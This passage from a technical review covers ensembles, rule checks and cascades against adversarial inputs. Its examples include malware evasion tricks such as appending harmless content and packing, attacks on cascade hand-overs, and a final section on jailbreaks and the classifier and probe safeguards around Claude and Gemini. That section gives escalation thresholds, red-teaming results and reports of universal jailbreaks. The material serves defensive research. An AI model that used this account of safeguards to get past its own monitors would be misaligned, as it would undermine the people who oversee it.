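An adaptive attacker would target all 19 networks. Gürel and colleagues could not run the usual gradient attack on the whole system because the image-processing software gives no useful gradient. Instead, they trained a single network to imitate KEMLP's answers, attacked that network and used the resulting images against KEMLP. With a budget of 8, KEMLP kept 76.2% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for the ordinary main model alone.

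The transferred attack was a weak test, because it was less effective than a direct attack even against the main model, which is the part of the system that is easiest to fool. Attacking the same model directly with PGD reduced its accuracy to 43.1%. The rules also added little when the main model was already robust. With a main model trained at a budget of 16, the rules raised accuracy under the transferred attack from 77.1% to 78.1% at that budget, but lowered it from 70.1% to 68.4% at a budget of 32.

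A stronger test would use the method that defeated other defences containing steps that block the gradient. The attacker could cut out the sign once, treat the outline as fixed, follow gradients through all the networks towards a wrong value of L, and then check each candidate image on the real system. Until someone runs such an attack, the figures in the table show only how well the rules correct the main model when it is the only one that fails.

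Gürel and colleagues also prove that more auxiliary models help, but they assume that the models' errors are independent once the true class is known, even on adversarial inputs. In their simplest case, the main model is always right on ordinary inputs and always wrong on adversarial ones. There are n permissive and n preventative models, each of which gives its evidence with probability a when it should and f when it should not. The system's accuracy is then at least

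1 − exp(−2n(a − f)²).

If a − f is 0.3, this is 83% with ten models of each kind and 97% with twenty. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that even programs written by separate teams can violate such an assumption, and an attacker who optimises one image against every model is trying to violate it.

### Certificates for systems with rules

A certificate can also cover attacks on the auxiliary models. *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) splits the proof into two steps. It first bounds how far a perturbation within the budget can move each network's output probability. It then bounds how far the final answer can move if all those probabilities change in the worst way at once.

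An invented example follows their illustration of a system that looks for cats. One network gives a probability p₁ that the image shows a cat, and another gives a probability p₂ that it shows an animal. A rule makes the combination "cat but not an animal" 20 times less likely. The final probability of a cat is

p₁r/(p₁r + 1 − p₁), with r = p₂ + (1 − p₂)/20.

Suppose the image shows a chair, with p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.1. If the attacker can raise each probability by up to 0.4, the cat network alone could give "cat" a probability of 0.6. The whole system gives at most 0.44, so its answer is safe even though the attacker has changed both networks' outputs. If the attacker can raise each probability by up to 0.5, the system's maximum rises to 0.59 and the guarantee fails.

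A person can do this calculation by hand for two networks. In general, the system has to add the probabilities of every combination of true and false statements, and each new statement doubles the number of combinations. Yang and colleagues prove that checking robustness is at least as hard as this kind of counting, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. They found workable bounds for particular types of graph. On a set of primate images, they report certified robustness of over 50% when an attacker could attack half of the networks with a Euclidean budget of 0.5. They picked that half at random, whereas a real attacker would choose the networks that matter most.

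*CARE* trains another neural network to approximate the sum, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of rules. It then treats the whole system as one classifier and applies randomised smoothing. The approximation may make some answers wrong, but it does not invalidate the certificate, because smoothing works for any classifier. The certificate also covers attacks that target the main and auxiliary models together.

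The table compares CARE with the best of the other methods in the same tests. The budget for PDF files is the number of changed features, and the other budgets are Euclidean distances.

| Task | Budget | Best other method | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kinds of animal | 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
| 50 five-letter words | 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| 12 road signs | 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| Malicious PDF files | 7 features | 53.8% | 54.5% |

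The largest gain was on words, where the rules contain the most redundancy. Any three of a word's five letters were enough to identify it, so the rules could correct two misread letters, like an error-correcting code. The animal classifier had 1,562 rules about attributes such as fur and flippers, and 28 about how the animals are grouped, for instance that a big cat must be a lion or a tiger. On road signs, the task closest to KEMLP's, the rules added only about one point.

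For PDF files, the introduction to *CARE* reports 54.5% for its method and 22.6% for an ordinary ensemble. A single network that learned to predict the same attributes, without any rules, reached 53.8%, so the extra labels account for nearly all of the improvement at this budget. At budgets of four to six features, CARE led that network by about four points. The rules for PDF files are also less reliable than those for signs. A stop sign has eight sides by regulation, but a malicious PDF only tends to have certain features, and its author can change them.

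Each animal attribute has its own large network. With 85 attribute networks and the main one, certifying a single image on 10,000 noisy copies takes at least 860,000 network runs. Using fewer attributes requires less computation but raises certified accuracy less. In one setting, certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 was 46.2% without rules, 50.0% with ten auxiliary networks and 66.4% with all of them.

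The number of rules people can write is another limit. The full German dataset has 43 types of sign, but Gürel and colleagues used 12 because covering them all would have taken too much engineering work. They expect each new application to need its own experts and rules.

### Rules that cancel an alarm

A consistency check weighs a rule's result against other evidence, whereas an override lets the rule decide the case alone. An override's effect on security depends on whether it adds an alarm or cancels one.

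The security note *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (CERT Coordination Center, 2019) describes a failure of a system designed to recognise trusted software. Cylance's antivirus product classified programs using a neural network that was part of an ensemble. The ensemble's unusual design let the product allowlist certain software, or recognise it as safe. Researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber worked out which features the product relied on and found that appending certain text to a malicious program usually made the product classify it as harmless. The attacker did not have to rewrite the malware or understand how it worked.

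The attack reportedly succeeded on about 85% of the malicious files tested, and on 50% in Cylance's own tests. The CERT Coordination Center considered the difference unimportant because an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

Cylance released a patch three days after the researchers published their findings. It made three changes:

- The software that reads each file now looks for signs of tampering and keeps manipulated features from affecting the score.
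- The model detects when a few features have a disproportionate influence.
- Cylance removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

Cylance described the problem as fully fixed. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this on successful attacks against neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, but said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such attacks harder.

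It nevertheless advised developers to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning. The two recommendations are compatible if the rules can only add alarms. Suppose a model misses 10% of malicious files. A signature list that catches 30% of those misses lowers the overall miss rate to 7%. Even if the attacker learns to avoid every signature, the miss rate only returns to 10%. Now suppose the developer adds a rule that clears trusted software, and an attacker can make 85% of malicious files satisfy it, independently of what the model would have decided. The system then blocks only 15% of the 90% that the model would have caught, and the miss rate rises to 86.5%.

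A rule that only adds alarms cannot help malware get through, although it may block more harmless files. A rule that cancels alarms reduces false alarms but gives the attacker a way around every other layer. Developers still need cancelling rules because blocking a popular program can affect millions of users. Such a rule is much safer if it requires an exact match with a known file, for example by checking its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single byte. An attacker can make malware resemble trusted software by adding text to it, but this cannot give it the same hash.

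CERT Coordination Center also advised organisations that use such products to add checks elsewhere, for instance in the mail server or the web proxy.

### An any-alarm system in open competition

Microsoft's 2020 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition tested such a combination against independent attackers. Each defence had to catch at least 90% of ordinary malware, wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless files, and decide within five seconds. Attackers then received 50 malicious Windows programs and could submit altered versions of up to 2 MB, seeing only the verdict, "malicious" or "harmless". The organisers ran each successful file to check that it still behaved as before.

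The winning defence was PEberus, which Quiring, Pirch and colleagues (2020), in *Against All Odds*, describe. It has ten components, and any one of them can block a file:

| Component | What raises the alarm |
|---|---|
| Gap check | Data in the spaces between a program's sections, which are normally empty |
| Appended-data check | An unusually large part of the file lies after the program's end |
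| Duplicate check | Two identical sections |
| Four decision-tree models | A suspicious combination of features |
| Monotonic model | Byte patterns typical of malware |
| Signatures | A match with a hand-written rule for a known malware family |
| History check | Close resemblance to a file that PEberus has already blocked |

The first three components look for places where an attacker can add data without affecting how the program runs. Adding harmless-looking content there is easy, so these checks force the attacker to make harder changes to the program's working parts.

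The four decision-tree models use features from a public collection of over a million Windows programs. None uses the file header, because an attacker can easily edit details such as the date. Three also ignore data beyond the program's size in memory. Two of these three leave out statistics that added content can distort, each trained on data from a different year.

The monotonic model counts byte patterns, and adding content to a file can never lower the score. Such models miss more malware, but the system's other components can still flag the files this one misses. The monotonic model therefore harms the system only through its false alarms, which need to be rare. If the ten components raised false alarms independently and equally often, each would need a false alarm rate near 0.1% for the whole system to meet the 1% limit.

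Five attackers took part. The organisers ranked the defences by the share of all working evasive files that got past each one. An evasive file was one that had fooled at least one of the three defences:

| Defence | Share of evasive files that got through |
|---|---|
| PEberus | 23% |
| The defence of a team called needforspeed | 58% |
| Baseline supplied by the organisers | 94% |

The 23% is a share of the attempts that fooled at least one defence, not of all attempts. The three defences can still be compared fairly because they all faced the same files.

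One attacker used an automated search to add content from harmless programs to the malware. None of these files got past PEberus, although adding text had been enough to evade Cylance's product a year earlier. Another attacker signed the malware with digital certificates he had made himself, and 18% of the files got past PEberus.

Only needforspeed, which also competed as an attacker, got all 50 programs through. The team hid each one in encoded form inside another program, which unpacked it when it ran. This defeated all ten components because, although they used different features and methods, they all examined files without running them and could detect malicious code only if it was visible in the file. Quiring and colleagues suggest running suspicious files in a controlled environment and watching what they do. They had ruled this out for the competition because of the five-second limit.

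The history check was meant to stop attackers who submit many slightly different versions of a file. But needforspeed tested its attacks on its own models first and needed only 741 queries in total. The check could also help an attacker cause false alarms. The attacker might submit a popular program with a small malicious addition, and once PEberus had blocked it, PEberus might also block the genuine program for being too similar to the malicious version.

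The competition scored only complete systems, so the results do not show how much each component contributed. They are good evidence that an any-alarm combination can make existing attacks much less successful within a strict limit on false alarms. They are weaker evidence about an attacker who knows the design, because the competition's attackers saw only verdicts. Quiring and colleagues also note that most of these attackers relied on their knowledge of malware and did not attack the learned models systematically.

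### When a simple rule takes over

Control engineers have a well-developed way of using a simple rule as a fallback. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the *Simplex architecture*, which pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can prove safe. A monitor decides which of them is in charge:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
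2. The monitor checks whether the system would remain in a state from which the simple controller could still keep it safe.
3. If so, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

The safety proof covers only the monitor, the simple controller and the physical system. It holds however badly the complex controller behaves, so engineers can use a neural network for that controller without proving anything about the network.

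A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared after a half-second delay covers 10 metres during the delay and another 40 while braking. A monitor that brakes whenever a stationary obstacle is 50 metres away therefore prevents a collision, whatever the complex controller outputs. The proof depends on correct measurements of speed and distance and on brakes that work as expected.

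The same monitor can compare a distance with a limit because it measures the distance, but it cannot check whether a sign is a stop sign because it has no independent measurement of the sign's class. If it had one, the system could use that measurement instead of the classifier. Malware detection has the same problem. A program can easily check whether another program has sorted a list correctly, but nobody has a simple and reliable test of whether an unfamiliar file is malicious.

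A simple fallback rule for classification is usually less accurate than the model it replaces. One exception is a rule that allows only files that exactly match those on an approved list. If every file on the list is safe, the rule lets no malware through, but it also blocks all new software. That may be acceptable on a machine that controls a factory, where software rarely changes, but not on most personal computers. An attacker who deliberately triggers this fallback can still disrupt the service, but cannot use it to get malware accepted.

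Simplex is more useful after classification, where it can limit the damage from a wrong answer. A car can keep a safe distance from obstacles even if it misreads a speed limit. A mail system can open a doubtful attachment in an isolated environment, so a missed virus cannot reach other files. In both cases, the safety argument no longer requires every classification to be correct.

### What official rules and guidance require

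Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, treats faults and attacks separately. It requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and allows developers to achieve this through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. It also requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples.

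The article permits redundancy but does not require it, and it mentions redundancy in connection with faults, not attacks. A developer therefore cannot assume that adding a second model satisfies the requirement on adversarial inputs. The article also sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy.

It also covers fewer systems than one might expect. The Act's list of high-risk uses excludes biometric systems that only confirm a claimed identity, and most requirements for cars come from separate vehicle legislation. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists directly, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

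The 2025 edition of the *Adversarial Machine Learning* taxonomy, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists three classes of defence that have proved resilient against adversarial inputs: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which proves properties of a network mathematically. It does not list ensembles and layered filters as a separate class, although a developer can apply all three methods to the members of an ensemble.

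## Cascades that pass an input to the next classifier

A fallback can also be another classifier. In a *cascade*, each classifier either classifies the input or passes it on, which saves computation if the early members need little of it and can handle most inputs. An attacker can also target the hand-over, because a small change to the input may change which member classifies it, even if each member answers only when its confidence is high.

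### Why sound members can make an unsound cascade

The problem is clearest when every member can certify some of its answers against perturbations within the budget ε. A member is *sound* if its certificates are always correct. The cascade outputs the answer of the first member to certify its answer, and treats it as certified. If no member does, the cascade outputs the last member's answer without a certificate.

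Mangal, Wang and colleagues prove in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that such a cascade can issue false certificates even if every member is sound. Their counterexample has two classifiers and two inputs, x and x′, no more than ε apart. At x, the first classifier does not certify its answer and the second certifies class y, so the cascade certifies y. At x′, the first classifier certifies a different class, y′, so the cascade's answer changes within the radius ε it had certified.

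In an invented example, each file is a point on a line and ε is 1. The first classifier labels a file "harmless" if its position is above 0, and the second labels it "malicious" if its position is below 2.2. Each classifier certifies its answer if the file is more than 1 away from that classifier's own boundary.

| | Malicious file at 0.8 | Same file moved to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier | harmless, not certified | harmless, certified |
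| Second classifier | malicious, certified | malicious, not certified |
| Cascade | malicious, certified | harmless, certified |

Neither classifier changed its answer. The attacker moved the file further from the first classifier's boundary. That classifier could then certify its wrong answer, so the cascade did not pass the file to the second. The second classifier's certificate at 0.8 was correct, but it covered only that classifier's own answer. A certificate for the cascade would also need a proof that the first classifier cannot certify an answer for any input within the radius.

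The hand-over can also invalidate a guarantee that held for the first classifier alone. Suppose the first classifier correctly certifies a file at 1.1 as harmless. Moving the file to 0.9 does not change that classifier's answer, but puts the file too close to its boundary to be certified. The cascade then passes the file to the second classifier, which certifies it as malicious. A step of 0.2 therefore changes the cascade's answer, while changing the first classifier's answer would take a step of 1.1.

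### Attacking the hand-over

Mangal and colleagues turned the proof into an attack called CasA. For each member it targets, CasA searches within the budget for an input on which all earlier members fail to certify and the target certifies a wrong answer. If the target is the last member, its wrong answer doesn't need to be certified, because the cascade uses that member's answer by default.

The attacker can ignore any other member that gives the cascade's answer y at the original input x. Such a member could help the attack only by certifying a wrong class at some x′ within ε of x. That certificate would also cover x, so the member would have to give the same wrong class at x, but it gives y there.

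The same reasoning gives a sound certificate for a cascade. If all the members answer y at x and the last one also certifies y, no hand-over caused by a perturbation within the budget can change the result. But this certificate covers only inputs that the last member could have certified alone, so it removes the reason for building the cascade.

Mangal and colleagues tested their attack on cascades of two to seven networks that Wong and colleagues had published in 2018. Each search took 100 PGD steps. Running the certification procedure at every step would have been slow, so the attack instead pushed the earlier members towards giving every class the same probability, which makes certification likely to fail, and raised the target's score for the wrong class.

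The table shows results for the smaller networks, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The certified figures include only images that a model both classifies correctly and certifies.

| Dataset and budget | Best single member, certified | Cascade, claimed as certified | Cascade, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ 0.1 | 95.5% | 96.3% | 11.2% |
| MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | 56.2% | 65.4% | 7.7% |
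| MNIST, Euclidean 1.58 | 43.5% | 75.6% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 2/255 | 46.4% | 56.7% | 50.1% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 20.6% | 28.3% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 36/255 | 46.1% | 49.9% | 49.3% |

In the second row, the attack found adversarial inputs for 88.9% of the images that the cascade had classified correctly and certified. In the first row, the cascade's claimed certified accuracy was less than one point above the accuracy proven for its best member, and the attack reduced the cascade's accuracy by 85 points.

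Wong and colleagues' training method probably explains part of this collapse. They trained each later member only on images that the earlier members could not certify. When the first member certifies about 95% of the digits, the later ones are trained on few, unusual images and may do badly on ordinary digits. An attacker then only has to make an ordinary digit slightly harder to certify for it to reach a member that was not trained on such digits. The training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images. For MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the best single member classified 85.2% of them correctly, and the cascade only 65.8%.

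In experiments by Mangal and colleagues, a cascade's accuracy under attack was lower than the certified accuracy of its best member in 7 of 15 comparisons, all on MNIST, and higher in all seven comparisons on CIFAR-10. Their paper nevertheless describes it as almost always lower. The results do not prove that the CIFAR-10 cascades are more robust, because a stronger attack might lower their accuracy. For one MNIST cascade, using the real certification procedure instead of the substitute cut accuracy from 7.7% to 4.9%, although each batch took about 70 times as long. The attack found false certificates in every cascade, so none of the claimed figures is valid.

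### A vote that respects the certificates

Mangal and colleagues also propose a sound way to combine certified classifiers using only their answers and certificates. Each member has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The class with the greatest total weight wins, and the ensemble certifies it if

certified weight for the winner > all uncertified weight + certified weight for any other class.

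An attack within the budget cannot change the answers of members that have a certificate. In the worst case, all the others switch to the strongest rival, but the inequality ensures that the winner still has more weight. This resembles the counting rule for votes over parts of an input, with the uncertified members in place of those an attack can reach. For the file at 0.8 in the earlier example, the two classifiers have equal weights and only one has a certificate, so the vote correctly gets none.

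The vote helps only if the members are robust on partly different inputs but still overlap. Suppose each of three equally weighted members classifies 50 of 100 images correctly with a certificate:

| Images | Members that certify the right answer |
|---|---|
| 1–25 | A and C |
| 26–50 | A and B |
| 51–75 | B and C |
| 76–100 | none |

Two of the three members certify each of the first 75 images, so the vote certifies 75%. This is the best possible result for three such members, because each image needs two certificates and there are only 150 in total. If all three certified the same 50 images, the vote would certify 50%. Two members that certified no images in common could not certify anything together.

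None of the ensembles that Mangal and colleagues tested had the right balance. The cascade members overlapped too little, and an equal vote among the members listed in the first row of the attack results certified only 0.01% of images. Optimising the weights instead usually gave one member more than 99% of the total, so the ensemble was in practice its best member alone.

Mangal and colleagues then trained three networks on all the data, differing only in their random starting weights and the randomness of training. These networks were too similar for voting to help. On MNIST, an equal vote certified 95.56%, compared with 95.61% for the best member. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255, it certified 43.5%, compared with 46.4%. Optimised voting weights did worse still, at 42.4%, so the method cannot be relied on to match the best member. They leave open how to train members that overlap by the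 right amount.

### Certifying the choice of classifier

Another way to make the hand-over safe is to treat the decision to hand over as a classifier in its own right and certify that too. Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, call their version of this design ACE. It has a certification network C, whose answers are often provable, a more accurate core network K without guarantees, and a selector S that outputs 1 or 0:

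output = S(x)·C(x) + (1 − S(x))·K(x).

If S is provably 1 and C provably gives class y for every input within the budget, then the output is y for all of those inputs. An attacker can no longer evade the certificate by getting an input sent to the core network.

The selector can be a separate network trained to recognise inputs that C can certify, or it can measure the entropy of C's output and choose C when the entropy is below a threshold θ. In both cases, the proof comes from calculating the range of the selector's output over all inputs within the budget. If the whole range lies on one side of the threshold, no attack within the budget can change the choice.

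On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 2/255, ACE classified 90.1% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 27.5%. Müller and colleagues report that earlier certified defences lost much more ordinary accuracy for a similar level of certified robustness. According to the documentation for the published code, eth-sri's *ACE*, attempts to certify the core network usually fail, so in practice ACE's certificates depend on C.

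Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, extend the design to larger networks with a version called ACES, which uses randomised smoothing for both the selector and the certification network. For each image, they make 100,000 noisy copies and count how often the selector chooses the certification network and how often that network gives its leading class. From these counts they calculate lower bounds p_S and p_C on the true shares. The certified radius is

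R = σ·Φ⁻¹(the smaller of p_S and p_C).

With σ = 0.5, a certification network that agrees on 99% of the copies would by itself have a radius of 1.16. If the selector chooses it on only 80% of the copies, the system's radius falls to 0.42. Since either estimate could be wrong, each is allowed a 1 in 2,000 risk of error, which keeps the total risk within 1 in 1,000.

When the selector clearly selects the core network, ACES returns that network's answer with a radius of zero, meaning no guarantee. When the selector's choice is too uncertain, ACES returns an answer only if the two networks give the same one, also without a guarantee. Otherwise it returns no answer.

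The threshold θ lets the operator trade ordinary accuracy for certificates without retraining. The table shows results on ImageNet with σ = 0.5 and a Euclidean radius of 1.0. The last column gives the share of images for which the choice of the certification network is itself certified at that radius.

| Threshold θ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Certified choice |
|---|---|---|---|
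| 0 (core network only) | 83.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 39.2% | 62.8% |
| 1 (certification network only) | 57.2% | 42.2% | 100% |

Moving from the core network alone to θ = 0.1 lowers ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points and raises certified accuracy by 28.2 points. The tests used 500 images, so chance could shift these figures by several points. Certification and prediction took almost 24 hours on one graphics card, or nearly three minutes per image.

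The 80.0% and the 28.2% describe different situations. At θ = 0.1, more than half of the images go to the core network or get no clear choice, and an attacker may be able to fool the system on all of these. ACES suits an operator who faces occasional attacks and needs good accuracy the rest of the time. The core network never gives certified answers, so it doesn't help an operator who acts only on those.

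### Routing inside a single network

Many large language models now have an internal hand-over. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, a small router sends each token, a word or piece of a word, to a few of many sub-networks called experts. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) suggests that specialised experts do well when a perturbation leaves the routing intact but can do harm when it sends an input to the wrong expert.

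*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports a test in which the attacker targets the router and the chosen expert together. A tolerance setting controls how vulnerable an expert may be to kinds of perturbation outside its speciality. Raising the setting from 2 to 10 let in more specialised experts and improved accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 images and under standard attacks. But accuracy under the joint attack fell from 14.6% to 9.7%, a drop that the standard tests alone would have missed.

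Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertMoE*, try to certify the routing of such language models for text classification. They found that changing the input altered the choice of experts for more than half of the tokens in two models. Demanding that the choice never change would therefore rule out almost every certificate. Their method asks for less:

1. Mask random words in the text many times, and record which experts the model uses most.
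2. Certify that, if an attacker changes up to a given number of words, the most-used experts still come from a somewhat larger pool.
3. Build a smaller network containing only the experts in that pool, and certify its answer by the same kind of masking.
4. Combine the two certified radii into one for the whole procedure.

A larger pool is easier to certify but constrains the routing less. Wang and colleagues report that standard attacks broke more than 30% of the certificates from existing methods on SST-2, a dataset of sentences labelled positive or negative. Their method reduced this share to zero in the best case but took about twice as long to run.

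They blame the broken certificates on changes in routing, but this explanation is doubtful. A network with a router is a single function of its input, as long as only the input affects the routing. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any such function, however abruptly it changes, and smoothing by masking rests on the same principle. The attacks may instead have fooled the unsmoothed model, which a smoothing certificate does not cover, or the certificates may have relied on approximations. The new method also has a gap, because it counts experts over a whole text, so a single token might still go to an expert outside the pool.

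A designer can also smooth the whole cascade, as *CARE* does with its rules, so that the certificate covers the hand-over too. But every member must then classify noisy inputs, including the accurate core network, which ACES runs on the clean image.

### Testing whether the hand-over is stable

Cascades without certificates have the same weakness. Suppose a mail service first runs a fast classifier, which allows files that look clearly harmless, blocks those that look clearly malicious and passes the rest to a slower, more thorough classifier. Out of 1,000 malicious files, an attacker can alter 300 so that the fast classifier allows them, and 200 so that the thorough one would. The cascade lets at least 300 through, so it is weaker than the thorough classifier alone, which would let through 200.

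As with hand-written rules, the designer can prevent this attack by allowing the lightweight classifier to block files but not to clear them. If either classifier then certifies that a file is malicious, the certificate holds for the whole cascade. However, the thorough classifier must run on almost every harmless file, which removes most of the saving in computation.

Training a router well on ordinary data does not secure it against adversarial inputs. In *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026) prove that their method of training the classifiers and router together leads towards the best balance between errors and computation. The proof assumes inputs drawn from a fixed distribution, so it does not cover inputs that an attacker chooses.

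A designer should check, for each test input, whether any change within the attack budget can alter which classifier decides. If no change can, the cascade is as robust on that input as the classifier that decides. If some change can, every classifier that the attacker can cause to decide must be correct on all the altered inputs it decides.

With a certified selector, the designer can answer this question with a proof. Without one, the designer has to attack the routing by searching for inputs that both make the cascade switch to another member and make that member wrong. The results should include how often the deciding member changed and how often the final answer changed. If the deciding member hardly ever changes, the designer should test the search on a cascade whose hand-over is known to be easy to change before concluding that the routing is stable.

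## Layered safeguards around language models

Large language models can help with dangerous tasks. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get round this training, may still get an answer. Developers therefore add classifiers that screen requests and answers for harmful content. To fool these classifiers, attackers can write any text they like, with no perturbation budget, as long as the model's answer is still useful to them.

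### What each safeguard reads

An *input classifier* judges the user's prompt, an *output classifier* judges the model's answer, and an *exchange classifier* judges the two together. All three are often language models, which makes them expensive to run on every conversation.

A *probe* needs much less computation than a separate classifier. While a language model processes text, it computes thousands of internal numbers, its *activations*, for every token. A linear probe scores harmfulness with a weighted sum of these numbers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on all 46 layers of one open model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many, because it has to process the text from scratch.

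Users see an answer while the model is still writing it, so a probe has to judge text before it is complete. This makes training harder because each example has a single label for the whole exchange. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless chemistry lesson and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the lesson. Cunningham and colleagues instead give each token a weight proportional to exp(z), where z is the probe's average raw score over the last 16 tokens. A token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. Training therefore penalises the probe very little for rating the lesson as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm.

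Developers often arrange these classifiers as a cascade, in which a cheap one checks every exchange and *escalates* only some to a costly one.

### A probe and a classifier with one combined score

Cunningham and colleagues work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Their system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores every exchange. If the score exceeds a threshold, an exchange classifier built from a smaller Claude model scores it too, and the system combines the two:

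z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

Each z is a *logit*, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. If the probe's estimate is 90% and the classifier's is 30%, their logits are 2.20 and −0.85. The combined logit is 0.83, which corresponds to 70%. A confident member therefore has more influence than it would in a vote. As with other averages, one very low score can cancel a high one.

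The classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe escalates, so the escalation threshold has to be low. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal, so more than 99% of escalated exchanges passed.

Combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. The test used about 7,000 exchanges from Anthropic's earlier *red-teaming*, in which a developer pays people to attack its system and report the weaknesses. The probe and the small external classifier together stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, while combining two external classifiers of different sizes helped only a little. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the difference to correlation. The two external classifiers ranked the exchanges more similarly than the probe and the small classifier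 did, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. The probe's input is Claude's internal processing of the text rather than the text itself, which the external classifiers use.

This explanation is plausible but not fully tested. Two classifiers can rank most exchanges differently and still miss the same few attacks. The exchanges came from a fixed collection, so nobody had crafted them to fool this pair. The researchers also chose the weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used to test it, but this probably matters little, since equal weights did almost as well.

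Anthropic then paid people to attack the complete system, as it had done with three earlier designs. It was mainly looking for *universal jailbreaks*, which work on most questions in a field. The table counts *high-risk vulnerabilities*, attacks that got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Costs are relative to that of the oldest design.

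| System | Cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system costs about a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier, although part of the saving comes from newer models and other engineering improvements. It refuses slightly more traffic than the two designs before it.

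The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the final system had been as vulnerable per attempt as the cascade before it, 198,000 attempts would have revealed 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none would have been 48%. Even at the oldest system's rate, that chance would have been about 12%. Conditions also changed between campaigns, as Anthropic revised the rewards, replaced four of the eight questions and used the designs to protect different Claude models.

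Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. This is encouraging but does not prove that none exists. Participants also failed to find an attack that made the earlier cascade answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic built the system, organised the red-teaming and reported the results itself.

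### Asking a larger model when the probe is unsure

Google DeepMind has also published a study of safeguards for its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard to classify because people who defend computers ask similar questions. The study covers only prompts, not the model's answers.

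Their cascade has two thresholds:

- If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, the cascade allows the prompt.
- If the score is at or above τ₂, it flags the prompt.
- If the score lies between them, a Gemini model decides.

The cascade's error was lowest when it consulted Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts. At a cheaper setting, it cost about a fiftieth as much as Gemini alone and made fewer errors by the study's measure.

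A cascade can improve by consulting its larger model less often. Its decisions differ from the larger model's only on inputs that the smaller model decides, so the cascade does better whenever the smaller model makes fewer errors on those inputs. The probe seems to have made fewer errors than the larger model when its score was extreme. However, the error bars are wide and overlap at most settings, so chance could explain the improvement.

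The error measure also favours systems that rarely flag ordinary prompts, because it counts such a false alarm ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A low overall error can therefore hide many misses, as these figures for single classifiers show:

| Classifier | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | Short attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Automated red-teaming missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
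| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 13.5% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 16.0% | 20.9% | 33.9% |
| Probe used in the cascade | 0.7% | 8.6% | 26.3% | 42.5% |

Much of the study concerns a different problem, that probes trained on short prompts may fail on very long ones. A simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt. The chosen probe takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, and it worked on prompts of up to a million tokens after training only on short ones. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

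*CT0* (2026) reports a cascade that did not beat its costly member. A fast classifier screened 300 harmful and 210 harmless requests and sent 129 doubtful ones to a slower judge:

| System | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier alone | 264 of 300 | 13 of 210 |
| Judge alone | 289 of 300 | 30 of 210 |
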